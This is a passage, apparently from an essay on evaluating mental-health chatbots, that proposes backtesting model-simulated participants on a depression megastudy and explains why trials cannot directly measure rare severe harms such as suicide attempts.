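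A cheaper first test could use the depression megastudy. Researchers could take a model trained only on data from before the results were published, and have it simulate the participants and rank the 12 interventions by effectiveness. Failure would cast doubt on simulations of chatbot use, but success would not validate them, because most of the interventions are structured exercises rather than open-ended conversations.

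Even the full study would leave the most serious harms untested. Researchers can't ethically assign depressed people to a chatbot they expect to make them suicidal, so they would have to use chatbots they believe are safe and have clinicians monitor the participants. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes would also be too rare to compare in groups of 800. For those outcomes, evaluators would still have to rely on reports of what has happened to real users and on searches for dangerous replies, such as the audits by Weilnhammer and colleagues and Belli and colleagues.
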